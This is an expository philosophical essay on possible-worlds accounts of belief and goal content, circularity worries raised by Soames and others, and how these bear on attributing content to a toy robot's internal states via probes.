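# Possible worlds, circularity and what an AI system's beliefs and goals are about

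## Beliefs and goals as sets of possible worlds

A possible world is one complete way that things could be. The actual world is one, and a world that differs from it only in that it rained in Paris this morning is another. Philosophers use possible worlds to describe what people think and want, and AI researchers use much the same tools under other names. On this approach, the *content* of a belief, meaning how the believer takes the world to be, is the set of worlds in which the belief is true. The content of a goal is the set of worlds in which the goal comes about. Probability theory and decision theory already work with sets of this kind, so the approach appeals to anyone who wants to state exactly what an artificial system believes or is trying to bring about. The standing worry is circularity: in explaining what beliefs and goals are about, the theorist may already have assumed that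 something is about something.

### Propositions and worlds

A *proposition* is something that a person can believe or want, and that can be true or false. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and someone else might have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as fearing that it is true. Philosophers call believing, fearing, hoping and wanting *propositional attitudes* because each relates a person to a proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the usual reason for distinguishing a proposition from the words used to express it. Galileo might have stated his belief in Italian, but an English speaker who agrees with him believes the same thing.

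A belief and a desire can share a proposition and still differ in what philosophers call *direction of fit*. A belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, but a desire that doesn't match it need not involve any mistake and remains unsatisfied until the world changes.

Jago, in *Hyperintensional Propositions*, uses the example of the proposition that Anna loves Bec. On the possible-worlds account, this proposition is the set of all worlds according to which Anna loves Bec. Someone who believes it rules out every world outside the set and leaves open every world inside it. Another family of theories builds propositions out of parts. On one such theory, the proposition is an ordered list of Anna, the relation of loving, and Bec, whereas the set of worlds has no order and no separate component for Anna.

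A "world" here can be a way things might have been, rather than another universe. The philosopher David Lewis held that other worlds are concrete things of the same kind as our own surroundings, and just as real. Stalnaker (1976), in *Possible Worlds*, argued that one can accept possible worlds without accepting extra universes. He pointed out that the way things are is a property or state of the world, not the world itself, so a way things might have been can exist even if nothing is that way. "World-state" is therefore a less misleading term than "world".

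### A robot, a package and two rooms

A small example illustrates the account. A robot and a package are each in room A or room B, and the example ignores all other facts. This gives four world-states, written with the package's room first.

| World-state | Package | Robot | "The package is in A" | "The robot is where the package is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | true | true |
| AB | A | B | true | false |
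| BA | B | A | false | false |
| BB | B | B | false | true |

The belief that the package is in A has the content {AA, AB}. It rules out BA and BB, and it leaves open where the robot is. The goal that the robot be where the package is has the content {AA, BB}. If BA is the actual world, the belief is false and the robot has not reached its goal.

Logical relations between propositions become relations between sets. Suppose the robot also believes that it is in B, which is the proposition {AB, BB}. The conjunction of its two beliefs is their intersection, {AB}, which contains the only world-state compatible with both. One proposition entails another if its set is included in the other's. Since {AB} is included in {AA, AB}, "the package is in A and the robot is in B" entails "the package is in A". The negation of a proposition is the set of world-states outside it. A proposition is true at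 a world-state if its set contains that world-state, possible if its set has at least one member, and necessary if its set contains every world-state. Four world-states form sixteen sets, including the empty set, so there are sixteen propositions.

Some theorists replace the set with a function that assigns true to AA and AB and false to BA and BB. The function and the set carry the same information, and either one is a *possible-worlds proposition*.

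### Credences and utilities

AI researchers speak more often of a system's model, probabilities and goals than of its beliefs, credences and desires. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the two sets of terms as counterparts. He prefers the researchers' less loaded terms partly because they leave the question of whether AI systems have minds for later. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and one can say this without crediting it with a mental life. He also wants to cover the map-like representations in a mouse's brain, which are not in the form of sentences. Sets of possible worlds are one way to state the contents of such representations. The robot has beliefs and goals in this thin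 sense, which leaves open whether it has a mind.

In probability theory, the set of all world-states is the *sample space*, and a set of world-states is an *event*, so events are the same things as possible-worlds propositions. If the robot is certain that it is in room B and fairly confident that the package is in A, its credences might be 0.8 in AB, 0.2 in BB, and zero in the other two world-states. Its credence in a proposition is the sum of its credences in the world-states that belong to it. "The package is in A" contains AA and AB, so the robot's credence in it is 0 + 0.8 = 0.8.

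A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that represents what an agent prefers. Give AA and BB the utility 1 and the other two 0. If the robot walks to room A, the second letter changes and the first does not, so it ends up in AA with probability 0.8 and in BA with probability 0.2. Its expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability and summed, comes to 0.8. If it stays where it is, it ends up in AB with probability 0.8 and in BB with probability 0.2, and the expected utility is 0.2. So a robot that maximises expected utility walks. (The credences here concern the situation before the move and the utilities the situation after it. A fuller model would use whole histories as its world-states.)

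With utilities of 1 and 0, expected utility is the probability of reaching the goal, so a goal is a special case of a utility function. Other utility functions can rank outcomes more finely. A robot with utility 1 for AA and 0.5 for BB wants to be with the package and would rather be with it in A. The absolute size of the utilities matters little. Replacing 1 and 0 with 10 and 5 gives walking an expected utility of 9 and staying 6, so the robot makes the same choice as before. Chalmers notes that degrees of desire have no obvious absolute scale, and that utility may reduce to preference.

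The same set of worlds can be the content of a belief or a goal. A robot that *believes* {AA, BB} thinks it is already with the package and has no reason to look for it, while a robot that has {AA, BB} as its *goal* may well have to move. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, and that a researcher who finds only that the concept of war is active inside the system cannot tell which one it is.

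### What contents are, and what gives a state its content

All of this describes the robot's beliefs and goals from the outside. Now suppose the robot has a single internal unit, *u*, that is either on or off. An engineer reports that when *u* is on, the robot believes that the package is in A.

Someone could ask the engineer two questions about that content. The first is what sort of thing it is. The possible-worlds theorist answers that it is the set {AA, AB}; Jago's other camp answers that it is an ordered list containing the package, the relation of being in, and room A. The second question is why *u*'s being on has that content and not, say, {BA, BB}. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* puts this question in terms of thoughts: what makes a thought about horses about horses and not sheep? An answer to the second question is a *theory of content*. Chalmers borrows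 a distinction from linguistics to separate the two questions. Semantics gives the meaning of the plus sign, which is addition, and metasemantics gives the conditions that make it have that meaning, which might be the way a community uses it. Similarly, one theory might be that a certain kind of neuron represents edges, and another that it does so because edges cause it to fire.

The question of what contents are is separate from the question of how *u* got its content, though the two are easy to confuse. Writing {AA, AB} next to *u* doesn't explain what *u* is about, since one could just as easily write {BA, BB}. Something else must make one label right and the other wrong, perhaps what switches *u* on, or what the robot does once *u* is on. Two people can also agree completely about what ties *u* to the package's being in A and still disagree about whether the content is a set or a list.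 So a circular account of what contents are need not damage the account of how *u* got its content, and defining contents clearly won't fix that account if it is bad.

### What counts as circular

Wentworth (2024), in *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?*, imagines a tenant who asks a landlord what counts as a big dog. Any dog that's not small, says the landlord. And a small dog? Any dog that's not big. The natural complaint is that these definitions go round in a circle, but Wentworth argues that the circle is not what is wrong with them. Define x as y − 1, and y as x/2. Each definition uses the other term, and together they still settle both: x is −2 and y is −1. Now define x as y − 1 and y as x + 1. The second line only repeats the first, and x can be any number at all. The landlord's definitions fail in this second way. (Joint definitions can also fail by conflicting. If x is y −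 1 and y is x + 2, no numbers will do.)

Wentworth's practical example is clustering, in which a program sorts data points into groups. A group consists of the points that fit its parameters, and its parameters are an average over features of those points. Programs solve for both together and usually reach a solution that is at least locally unique, meaning that no other solution is close by. Wentworth can accept a handful of solutions, but he sees a continuum of them as a real problem.

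A *primitive* is a notion that a theory uses without defining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes a definition as adding a new term to an existing *ground language*. On the traditional account, a good definition lets one turn any sentence containing the new term into an equivalent sentence of the ground language. The definition doesn't define the ground language's own terms. Having primitives is not a defect, because a chain of definitions has to stop somewhere unless it is circular or endless. A notion that is primitive in one theory may well be defined in another.

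Some definitions that look circular are harmless. In arithmetic, m to the power 0 is 1, and m to the power n + 1 is m to the power n, times m. "To the power" appears on both sides of the second clause, but 2³ expands to 2² × 2 and eventually to 1 × 2 × 2 × 2, which contains no powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "circular definition" broadly enough to cover systems of interdependent definitions, and in that sense the pair that gave −2 and −1 is circular but harmless. The charge that would damage a theory of belief and desire is the narrower one that it relies on the notion it is meant to explain, and that its clauses don't settle anything without that notion.

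### Three places where circularity can enter

Defining a proposition as a set of world-states raises the question of what a world-state is. The philosopher Robert Adams, whose proposal Stalnaker discusses, defined worlds through "world-stories", which are sets of propositions that can all be true together and that include one from every contradictory pair. In the robot's case, eight of the sixteen propositions have AB as a member, one from each contradictory pair, and AB is the only world-state that belongs to all eight. So a theorist can define propositions in terms of world-states or world-states in terms of propositions, but a theorist who does both at once explains neither. Adams also cannot explain "can all be true together" as "are all true in some world", because he uses that phrase to define worlds.

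Stalnaker showed that the two approaches converge if Adams's theory also assumes that necessarily equivalent propositions are identical and that, for any set of propositions, there is a proposition that is true exactly when all of them are. The remaining difference, he wrote, is that "one takes as primitive what the other defines". Starting from worlds is therefore a choice of primitives and is not by itself circular. Soames (2014), in *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can't be Correct*, argues that it is the wrong choice because worlds and truth-values themselves need to be explained through propositions.

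Circularity can arise when beliefs are fixed by goals and goals by beliefs. Someone who believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella, but only if she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will help. The Internet Encyclopedia's survey of the attitudes calls this the *holism of the mental*: one cannot specify the behaviour that goes with one attitude without mentioning others. According to the survey, holism defeated the logical behaviourists' project of translating all talk of the mind into talk of behaviour. It did not defeat the views of philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle, who tied beliefs to dispositions but did not promise to remove other attitudes from the description.

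Chalmers cites a principle with the same structure, on which a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Suppose the robot starts in B and walks to A. It may believe that the package is in A and want to be with it, or believe that the package is in B and want to be away from it, a goal with the content {AB, BA}. If we knew which of these beliefs or which of these goals the robot had, we could infer the other from the walk, but the walk alone fits both pairs. This is like having one equation with two unknowns, so identifying both the belief and the goal would take further constraints, if it can be done at all. Lewis's *radical interpretation* addresses the general problem of determining a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together from the physical facts about that person.

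**In the interpreter's own representations.** Suppose a researcher records *u* over many runs, labels each run "package in A" or "package in B", and trains a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the label from the robot's internal activity. When the probe works, the researcher concludes that *u* represents that the package is in A. This conclusion relies on labels that were already about the package before the experiment, because the researcher understood them that way. The same is true of what Chalmers calls *thought logging*, a running list of a system's attitudes, if the entries are sentences that people already understand.

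How much this matters depends on the researcher's aim. If she wants to know what this robot takes to be the case, she can use her own English as the ground language without first having a theory of English. If she wants to explain how any state can be about anything, her explanation is circular, because it relies on English sentences already being about things. Even for the first aim, her choice of labels can mislead her. Suppose the robot stayed in room A throughout the recordings, so that only AA and BA came up. In those two world-states, "the package is in A" and "the robot is where the package is" have the same truth value. The probe would score perfectly whichever of the two *u* was about, and if she had written only the first label, she would have no reason to suspect that *u* was about the second.

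## The charge that worlds and truth-values cannot be the starting point

Scott Soames, a philosopher of language, set out his case against possible-worlds propositions in *New Thinking about Propositions* (2014), a book he wrote with Jeffrey King and Jeff Speaks. Speaks remarks in *Representational entities and representational acts* that all three dislike the idea that propositions could represent the world without any help from thinking subjects. They disagree about what should replace it.

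Soames starts from the roles of a proposition, which is what a sentence means and what a believer believes. Philosophers usually explain why a sentence is true or false by pointing to the proposition it expresses, so the proposition must be true or false without anyone interpreting it. If we had to give it a meaning first, it would be like a sentence, and we would need a further proposition to explain why it is true or false.

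### A set makes no claim

Soames asks what the set of worlds 1, 2 and 3 represents and whether it is true, and he finds the questions bizarre. Someone could use the set to claim that the actual world is in it, or just as well to claim that the actual world is not.

The example of the robot, its package and two rooms shows this. One engineer uses a set to list the world-states the robot leaves open, so she writes {AA, AB} to record that the robot thinks the package is in A. Her colleague lists the world-states the robot has ruled out, so when he writes {AA, AB}, he means that the robot thinks the package is in B. Nothing in the set makes her reading better than his. We can't use logic to choose between them either, because his convention has a perfectly good logic too. To combine two beliefs, she takes the intersection of their sets and he takes the union. For her, one belief entails another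 if its set is included in the other's, and for him, if its set includes the other's.

Replacing the set with a function that assigns true to AA and AB and false to BA and BB does not help either. Soames replaces true and false with the North Pole and the South Pole. The new function sorts the world-states into the same two groups, but nobody would think it represented anything until someone explained what the poles stood for. He sees no reason why the original function should represent anything without a similar explanation, and he thinks it seems to only because its readers already know what truth is.

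In a passage of *Inquiry* (1984) that Soames quotes, Stalnaker asks what the two truth-values are and answers that it does not matter, since "there is nothing essential to them except that there are exactly two of them". That is fair if the function only has to divide the world-states into two groups. But knowing that there are two values isn't enough to identify which group contains the world-states where the proposition is true. If we swap the values throughout, every proposition becomes its negation, even though there are still exactly two values.

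A defender can answer that Stalnaker never took the sets to represent anything by themselves. Fitts reads him this way in *The Propositional Benacerraf Problem*, treating the functions as models that come with an interpretation. He says that the two values could as well be 1 and 0, or a dog and a cat. Hartry Field had read Stalnaker differently in his review of *Inquiry*, where he wrote that the set of worlds in which Caesar crossed the Rubicon can be construed as representing the world as one in which he did. Fitts replies that it can be construed that way but needn't be, which is also Soames's observation. Fitts and Soames therefore agree that a set doesn't represent anything by itself, but they disagree over whether Stalnaker needed it to.

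### Truth and the two versions of the theory

Soames also argues that we understand truth by applying it to propositions. We can teach someone the word "red" by pointing to some things that are red and some that are not. He suggests that we can teach "true" through examples too, such as that the proposition that the earth is round is true if the earth is round and not true if it isn't. If we come to understand truth this way, a theorist can't use it to construct propositions.

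This argument bears more on the function version of the theory than on the set version, which contains no truth-values. A theorist who uses sets can say that a set is true at a world-state if it contains that world-state, and true without qualification if it contains the actual one. Soames could fairly object that she has merely chosen the first engineer's convention over the second's. But choosing a convention is different from relying on an unexplained notion of truth. She does, however, leave the notion of a world-state unexplained.

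### World-states as properties of the universe

Soames thinks possible-worlds propositions look plausible because of Stalnaker's picture of a world-state as a property that the universe might have. On this picture, AA corresponds to the proposition that the universe is in state AA. The function that assigns true to AA and AB corresponds to the proposition that the universe is in AA or in AB, which does represent something. Soames doesn't object to using this picture once we have an account of propositions and truth. But the picture can't explain what propositions are, because it already relies on propositions that predicate a state of the universe and are true when the universe is in that state. (To *predicate* a property of a thing is to represent the thing as having it.)

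Soames adds a difficulty about properties. Possible-worlds theorists typically treat a property as a function from world-states to sets of individuals. In the robot's case, the property of being in room A would be the function that gives {package, robot} for AA, {package} for AB, {robot} for BA and the empty set for BB. If AA is itself a property, it should also be a function of this kind, but then defining AA would require AA as an input. At least some properties, then, are not functions from world-states, and Soames concludes that there is no reason why propositions should be either. This last step is weaker than the others. A theorist could take the world-states as given and define only the remaining properties through them, although this would leave one kind of property unexplained.

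Early on, Stalnaker more or less accepted leaving possible worlds unexplained. In *Pragmatics* (1970), he noted that formal semantics generally takes them as primitive. He wrote that the notion perhaps needed some explanation, though he wasn't sure what kind, and that it had "enough intuitive content to make it fruitful in semantics". His much later book, *Propositions* (2022), instead opens with a spare theory of propositions in ordinary first-order logic, then uses that theory's commitments to justify adding a logic of possibility and necessity.

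### What "true at a world-state" means

Suppose a semantic theory for Spanish implies that "Mi libro es rojo" is true at a world-state if and only if my book is red at that world-state. In *Cognitive Propositions*, Schiffer quotes a dilemma that Soames built on this example in a later book, *Rethinking Language, Mind, and Meaning*. If "true at" is an undefined primitive, the result gives no information about what the sentence means. If it means that the proposition the sentence actually expresses would be true if that world-state obtained, the result is informative, but the theorist has relied on a prior notion of the proposition a sentence expresses and on the ordinary notion of truth.

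The word "actually" matters here because a sentence can be true at a world-state where it means nothing. In the table of the robot's four world-states, the sentence "The package is in A" has "true" in the row for AA. AA contains no English speakers, only a robot, a package and two rooms, so the sentence is true at AA because of what it means to us, the table's readers. Soames points out that a sentence can also be true at a world-state where people use it to mean something else. He concludes that "true at" is a technical substitute for ordinary truth and depends on it.

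Once we have the ordinary notions, truth conditions carry information about meaning. If we know that a sentence is true if and only if the package is in A, we know it doesn't mean that the package is in B. If we also know its truth-value at every world-state, we can rule out more. Even when the robot and the package are both in A, we can tell that the sentence doesn't mean "the robot is where the package is", because the two sentences differ in truth-value at AB. This narrows the meaning down to whatever is true at exactly the world-states where the sentence is true, though Soames argues separately that this is still too coarse. Without the ordinary notions, he says, we would learn nothing from a function that assigns the North Pole to some unexplained indices and the South Pole to others.

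The same dilemma applies to the robot's unit *u*. Suppose an engineer reports that *u* is true at AA and AB. If she already has grounds for thinking that *u* is about the package, the report is a reasonable way to record what she thinks. But if she offers it as the reason why *u* is about the package, she still has to say what relation between *u* and the world-states "true at" stands for, without mentioning *u*'s content.

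### Speaks: propositions need not represent

Soames assumes that a proposition has to represent something, but Speaks denies this. He identifies the proposition that Amelia talks with the property of being such that Amelia talks. If Amelia talks, everything has this property, including her house and the nearest rock, and if she doesn't, nothing has it. The proposition is true if something has the property. Properties, including this one, are not about anything. People's thoughts and sentences are about Amelia, but Speaks thinks he can account for that without supposing that the proposition is about her too.

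If he is right, the fact that a set of worlds represents nothing is no objection to it. Speaks also claims that his theory is more economical. It requires only properties and our ability to think about them, and Soames already accepts both.

Soames, in *Critique of Two Views*, another chapter of the 2014 book, replies that truth is a kind of accuracy. A map is accurate if it represents its territory as it is, and a proposition is true if it represents things as they are. This connection is lost if a proposition's being true is only a property's having instances. Soames also takes up a problem that Speaks had raised for his own view and left unsolved. Many things have the property of being in danger, but nobody would say that being in danger is *true*, so Speaks has to explain which properties are propositions. The problem matters for a belief such as the robot's belief that it is itself in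 room B. If what the robot believes is the property of being in B, which it ascribes to itself, then its belief could be true although what it believes isn't the sort of thing that can be true. Speaks avoids this by positing an attitude distinct from belief for such cases, which Soames considers a disadvantage.

Fitts prefers a cleaner version of the property view, on which propositions are properties with no gaps, and these are ways for the world to be. For example, the relation *_ loves _* has two gaps, and filling them with Bob and Mary gives the property *Bob loves Mary*, which has none. If a proposition represents the world as one in which Bob loves Mary, it is fair to ask why it does. Fitts thinks there is no matching question about a way for the world to be. A world in which Bob loves Mary has the property *Bob loves Mary*, and it makes no sense to ask why it has that property rather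 than another. In his terms, propositions of this kind are truth conditions rather than things that have them, a view he attributes to Stalnaker.

In *Clarifying and Improving the Cognitive Theory to Meet its Explanatory Burden*, his reply to Speaks, Soames also asks what makes the property of being such that Amelia talks the property it is. It isn't enough to say that a thing has it if and only if Amelia talks. Arithmetic is incomplete whatever Amelia does, so a thing has the property of being such that Amelia talks *and first-order arithmetic is incomplete* under the same condition. Speaks needs these to be two properties, since a person can believe one of the corresponding propositions and not the other. A theorist who is content with sets of worlds avoids this problem, but only because she has already accepted that her theory treats the two propositions as one.

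### A set with two members or a function with four

In 1965 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a problem about numbers that others have since extended to propositions. There are several ways of building the natural numbers out of sets. In one of them 3 is a member of 17 and in another it isn't, but both give the same arithmetic. If numbers were sets, it seems one of these constructions would have to be the right one. But it is hard to see what could make it right, so Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets.

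Fitts gives the parallel argument about propositions. The content of "the package is in A" could be the set {AA, AB}. It could also be the corresponding function, which set theory treats as a set of ordered pairs, one for each world-state. These are different objects, since the set has two members and the function has four. Each does everything the possible-worlds theorist asks of a proposition, and no discovery could favour one over the other, so the proposition is neither.

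Fitts contrasts this with more ordinary indeterminacy. The facts about a person's brain and betting behaviour may not settle whether her credence in rain is 0.5 or very slightly more. He thinks this is not a problem for the theory of credences, because further facts about her brain or behaviour could have settled it. The robot's credence of 0.8 might be indeterminate in the same way. But no further facts about the robot, its circuits or its surroundings would bear on the choice between the set and the function.

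Fitts's solution is to stop identifying the proposition with either the set or the function. He borrows a comparison from Stalnaker. We use a number to say how tall a man is, but we don't conclude that his height *is* a number, or worry about whether it is really the number in inches or the one in centimetres. We can pick out heights by numbers, once we have chosen a unit, because heights and positive numbers have enough structure in common. In the same way, the set and the function both pick out the package's being in A, which is what AA and AB have in common, and choosing between them is like choosing between inches and centimetres. Benacerraf's problem would arise only if there were rival candidates for the thing being modelled, and Fitts thinks there is just one, the property. He concedes that he relies on properties without explaining them. If they have a Benacerraf problem of their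 own, he says, it will affect the many philosophers who believe in properties, whatever they think about propositions.

Schiffer makes a related point about the ordered lists that some philosophers use as propositions. Soames argues that a list containing Fido and the property of being a dog has no truth conditions until someone interprets it. Schiffer agrees, but replies that the list is a model of the proposition, and that a model can lack features of the thing it models. He thinks Soames still has to show that the proposition has no truth conditions of its own. Anyone who uses a set of worlds as a model can give the same reply.

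### Starting from what agents do

Soames proposes to reverse the order of explanation and start with agents. A person who sees or imagines a mug as red thereby predicates redness of it. Creatures can do this long before they have any concept of a proposition. Some of them notice similarities among such episodes, acquire the concept, and begin to think about propositions themselves. They can then form the concept of truth, and after that think of a property as something that can be true of things. World-states come last, once these agents also have the idea of what could be the case but isn't. In Soames's account, a world-state is the property of making true a set of basic propositions that tell a complete story. For the robot's world-state AB, the story would be that the package is in A and the robot is in B. A proposition is true at AB if it follows a priori from that story, as "the robot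 is not where the package is" does.

On this theory a proposition is a type of mental act or event. The proposition that the mug is red is the type of event in which someone predicates redness of the mug, and to entertain the proposition is to perform that act. Soames explains how an event type can represent something by comparing it to a violent act. We call torture a violent act because the people who do it are violent. In the same derived sense, the act of predicating talking of Amelia represents her as talking because anyone who performs it represents her that way.

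When we judge that the mug is red, we predicate redness of it and also adopt that way of thinking of the mug as a possible basis for further thought or action. We don't do the second when we only imagine it as red. To believe that the mug is red is to judge, or be disposed to judge, that it is.

Speaks objects that he notices himself seeing, judging and asserting, but never notices a separate event of predicating. Soames answers that there is no separate event to notice. Punching a bag with my right hand and punching it with my left are two ways of punching it, and neither includes a separate punch made with no hand. Likewise, seeing the mug as red and imagining it as red are two ways of predicating redness of it.

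Another of Speaks's objections is harder to answer, and it concerns a world in which nobody has ever thought anything. On Soames's theory, the proposition that grass is green represents grass as green even there, so it is unclear what thinkers contribute. Soames could say that if anyone in that world were to judge that grass is green, they would be predicating greenness of grass. Speaks asks what would make this conditional true there. He suspects that the only candidate is the fact that the proposition already represents grass as green, in which case Soames has explained nothing.

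Speaks also doubts that event types take on the features of their instances. A particular dinner has a certain duration, but the type *eating dinner* doesn't. Suppose Bob predicates redness of a mug while eating an Oreo. His act is an instance of both *someone predicating redness of the mug* and *someone predicating redness of the mug while eating an Oreo*. As Speaks reads the theory, only the first type is a proposition, and he finds nothing in the theory to explain why.

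Schiffer questions what the reversal gains. Soames presents his theory as a way to avoid putting propositions in a Platonic realm beyond mind and matter. Schiffer replies that act types are properties, and that properties belong to that realm as much as traditional propositions do. He also develops an objection from the philosopher Gary Ostertag. The property of being blue applies to all and only blue things without any interpretation by us, and the only sensible explanation is that this is the property's nature. Schiffer asks why a defender of traditional propositions can't likewise say that it is in the nature of propositions to represent what they do. Hall's *Unity and Application* develops a theory of roughly this kind, which takes the representational properties of propositions as primitive.

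### Which events in the robot are predications?

An engineer who adopted Soames's order would look for acts of predication in the robot. Suppose the robot's camera picks up the package in room A, and *u* comes on. The engineer would have to decide whether the robot has just predicated being in A of the package. As Schiffer describes the theory, an agent who predicates a property of an object identifies the object and the property, and then predicates the property of the object. He adds that Soames defines neither identifying nor predicating. The single unit *u* has no part for the package or for the room, so inspecting the robot's internals won't show it doing these things.

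We could give the robot more structure, with one group of units active whenever it is dealing with the package and another active whenever it is dealing with room A. Both would be active when the camera finds the package in room A, which looks more like predication. But both would also be active if the robot was carrying the package in room B while working out how to reach a charger in room A. The package and the room would then only be two items on a list, and Soames himself insists, when discussing Bertrand Russell's theory of propositions, that in a mere list nothing is predicated of anything. Experiments on how networks bind properties to objects can show which items a network has combined, but the engineer also needs to know whether combining them in that way amounts to representing one as being in the other.

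For Soames, to predicate redness of a mug just is to think of the mug (or see it, or imagine it) as red, and the act is representational because to perform it is to represent. So to find out whether some event in the robot is a predication, the engineer has to find out whether the robot thereby represents the package as being in A, which is what she already wanted to know about *u*. This doesn't refute Soames, who set out to explain what propositions are by starting from agents who already represent things. A human reader can recognise such acts from her own case, but the engineer can't recognise the robot's acts that way, and the theory doesn't give her another way to start. It replaces two primitives, world-states and truth-values, with the act of predication, and whether the robot performs such acts is what is in dispute.

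The theory does give her a useful distinction between entertaining a proposition and judging it to be true. If the robot's planning program evaluates possible locations for the package, and the right units become active together, that event could count as entertaining the proposition that the package is in A. It would be a judgement only if it then played what Soames calls a "committing role", perhaps by sending the robot to A.

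Suppose the manufacturer loads the robot with a map on which the package is in A, and the robot hasn't used it yet. On Soames's account, the robot could already believe that the package is in A, as long as it is disposed to judge that it is, because he allows for beliefs that are purely dispositions, in agents who have never performed the relevant act. So Schiffer seems too harsh when he says Soames is making a "risky bet" that a brain state can be a belief only if an earlier event of predicating caused it. But some event inside the robot would have to be capable of being that judgement. If the robot went straight from the map to turning its wheels, with nothing in between that counted as predicating, it would have no beliefs at all in Soames's sense, however reliably it found packages.

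Complex contents raise a different problem. Suppose a sensor tells the robot only that the world-state isn't BA. The robot now believes that the package is in A or the robot is in B. In terms of sets, this is {AA, AB, BB}, the union of the sets for the two parts. It is harder to say what the robot has predicated of what. Soames suggests, as Schiffer quotes him, that an agent with a belief of this form represents everything indiscriminately as being such that one or the other is the case. Schiffer finds this incredible, because someone who has never heard of him can think that Putin is in Washington or Obama is in Moscow without predicating anything of Schiffer's left ear. He also sees the beginnings of a regress. To predicate the property of being such that Putin is in Washington or Obama is in Moscow, one presumably has to understand what it would be for one or the other to be the case,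 and that is the thought the predication was meant to explain.

### Labelling states and explaining them

A thermometer's scale assigns numbers to temperatures, though the numbers themselves aren't about heat. A scale on which water boiled at 0 and froze at 100 would work just as well, as long as everyone knew which scale was in use. Schiffer thinks we use propositions in much the same way to index a person's functional states, which are internal states identified by their causes and effects. The index works because the logical relations among the propositions mirror the causal relations among the states. He argues that ordered lists can serve as such an index without our interpreting them, and the same seems true of sets. The actual world-state is either in {AA, AB} or not, whatever anyone takes the set to mean, and this is enough to give the sets relations of the kind that propositions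 have.

We can test this on the robot by adding a second unit, *v*, and supposing that the robot's goal is to be where the package is, {AA, BB}. The first engineer labels *u* being on with {AA, AB} and *v* being on with {AB, BB}. She labels each unit being off with the other two world-states. To predict what the robot will do, she finds the one world-state that the two current labels share and checks whether it belongs to the goal. If it doesn't, she predicts that the robot will walk to the other room. The table also shows what happens if she swaps the names of the rooms in every label.

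| *u* | *v* | Original labels leave | With the rooms swapped | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | AB | BA | walks |
| on | off | AA | BB | stays |
| off | on | BB | AA | stays |
| off | off | BA | AB | walks |

If the robot behaves as the last column predicts, the original labels are a useful index. The colleague who lists ruled-out world-states can make the same prediction with his own convention. He writes {BA, BB} for *u* being on and {AA, BA} for *v* being on, and takes the union when both are on. This rules out everything except AB, so he too predicts that the robot will walk. Soames is right that a set can be used in either way, but both conventions record the same states, and the two engineers need only note at the top of each notebook which one they are using.

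A third engineer uses the ordinary convention but accepts the labels with the rooms swapped. Like the colleague, she writes {BA, BB} for *u* being on and {AA, BA} for *v* being on, and she makes the same predictions about when the robot will walk. But she holds that when *u* is on, the robot thinks the package is in B, while he holds that the robot thinks it is in A. They disagree about what the robot thinks, not about notation, and neither the sets nor the walks can settle the disagreement because they are the same for both engineers.

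With temperature, the scale and the heat of the room together determine whether "20" is the right number. *u* needs a counterpart to the heat, and the obvious candidate is whatever switches *u* on. An engineer might justify the label {AA, AB} by saying that *u* comes on when the package is in A and goes off when it isn't. She may need to say much more to give a good theory of content, but so far she has mentioned only a package, two rooms and a circuit, without appealing to the truth of anything or to what *u* means. Stalnaker's own account of belief is of this general kind.

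Soames would still want to know what her world-states are, and she would have to answer if she claimed to be defining propositions. But to label the robot's states, she only needs to tell the rooms apart and see where things are, much as a physicist can measure temperatures without a view about what numbers are. His objection does apply to an engineer who says that *u* is about the package *because* its content is {AA, AB}, since the third engineer could say the same of {BA, BB}.

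## Where the set of worlds comes from and what it cannot distinguish

An engineer who labels *u* with {AA, AB} has already chosen a set of four world-states. If she had also tracked whether the package was sealed, there would have been eight, and her label for "the package is in A" would have had four members. The content she writes down therefore depends partly on where her list of world-states came from. Philosophers disagree about what world-states are, and engineers have two practical ways to list them.

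### Universes, sentences and propositions

On David Lewis's view, the list consists of concrete universes (or classes of them, at the robot's coarse level of detail). In Jago's example, a Lewisian world represents that there is a flying hedgehog by having one as a part, so nobody has to interpret anything. The theory requires belief in a great many universes, but it doesn't assume a language.

Anyone who finds that too much to believe can try building worlds out of sentences. Bricker's dissertation, *Worlds and Propositions* (1983), discusses two such proposals. Richard Jeffrey's "novels" are sets of sentences that can all be true together and that include, for each sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. Rudolf Carnap's state descriptions are built the same way, but from only the simplest sentences and their negations.

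The robot's case needs four simple sentences: "The package is in A", "The package is in B", and the same two about the robot. A state description affirms or denies each sentence, so there are sixteen state descriptions. Only four correspond to AA, AB, BA and BB. The other twelve put something in both rooms or in neither, which logic alone doesn't rule out. To exclude them, we have to know what "in" means and that packages aren't in two rooms at once. Bricker similarly points out that if sentences were consistent whenever their logical form allowed it, some worlds would contain married bachelors.

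The language must therefore already have meaning. Bricker considers whether this makes the construction circular, and he thinks the theorist can avoid the circularity. The facts about how people use their sentences may settle which sentences can be true together, and we can state those facts without mentioning worlds. That could satisfy someone who only wants to avoid believing in other worlds. Someone who wants to know how anything comes to be about anything would still need an account of how use gives sentences their meaning, and that account would be a theory of content.

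Adams's world-stories use propositions instead of sentences, so they need no language, but they take for granted the things an engineer might have hoped to define. In *Propositional Contingentism and Possible Worlds*, Masterman gives a careful version that leaves possibility undefined, and he proves that something is possible if and only if it is true in some world. His proof assumes that every proposition exists necessarily, which some philosophers deny. They think that if Masterman's parents had never met, Masterman would not have existed, and neither would the proposition that he doesn't exist. He argues that on one natural version of their view, they cannot adequately define a world.

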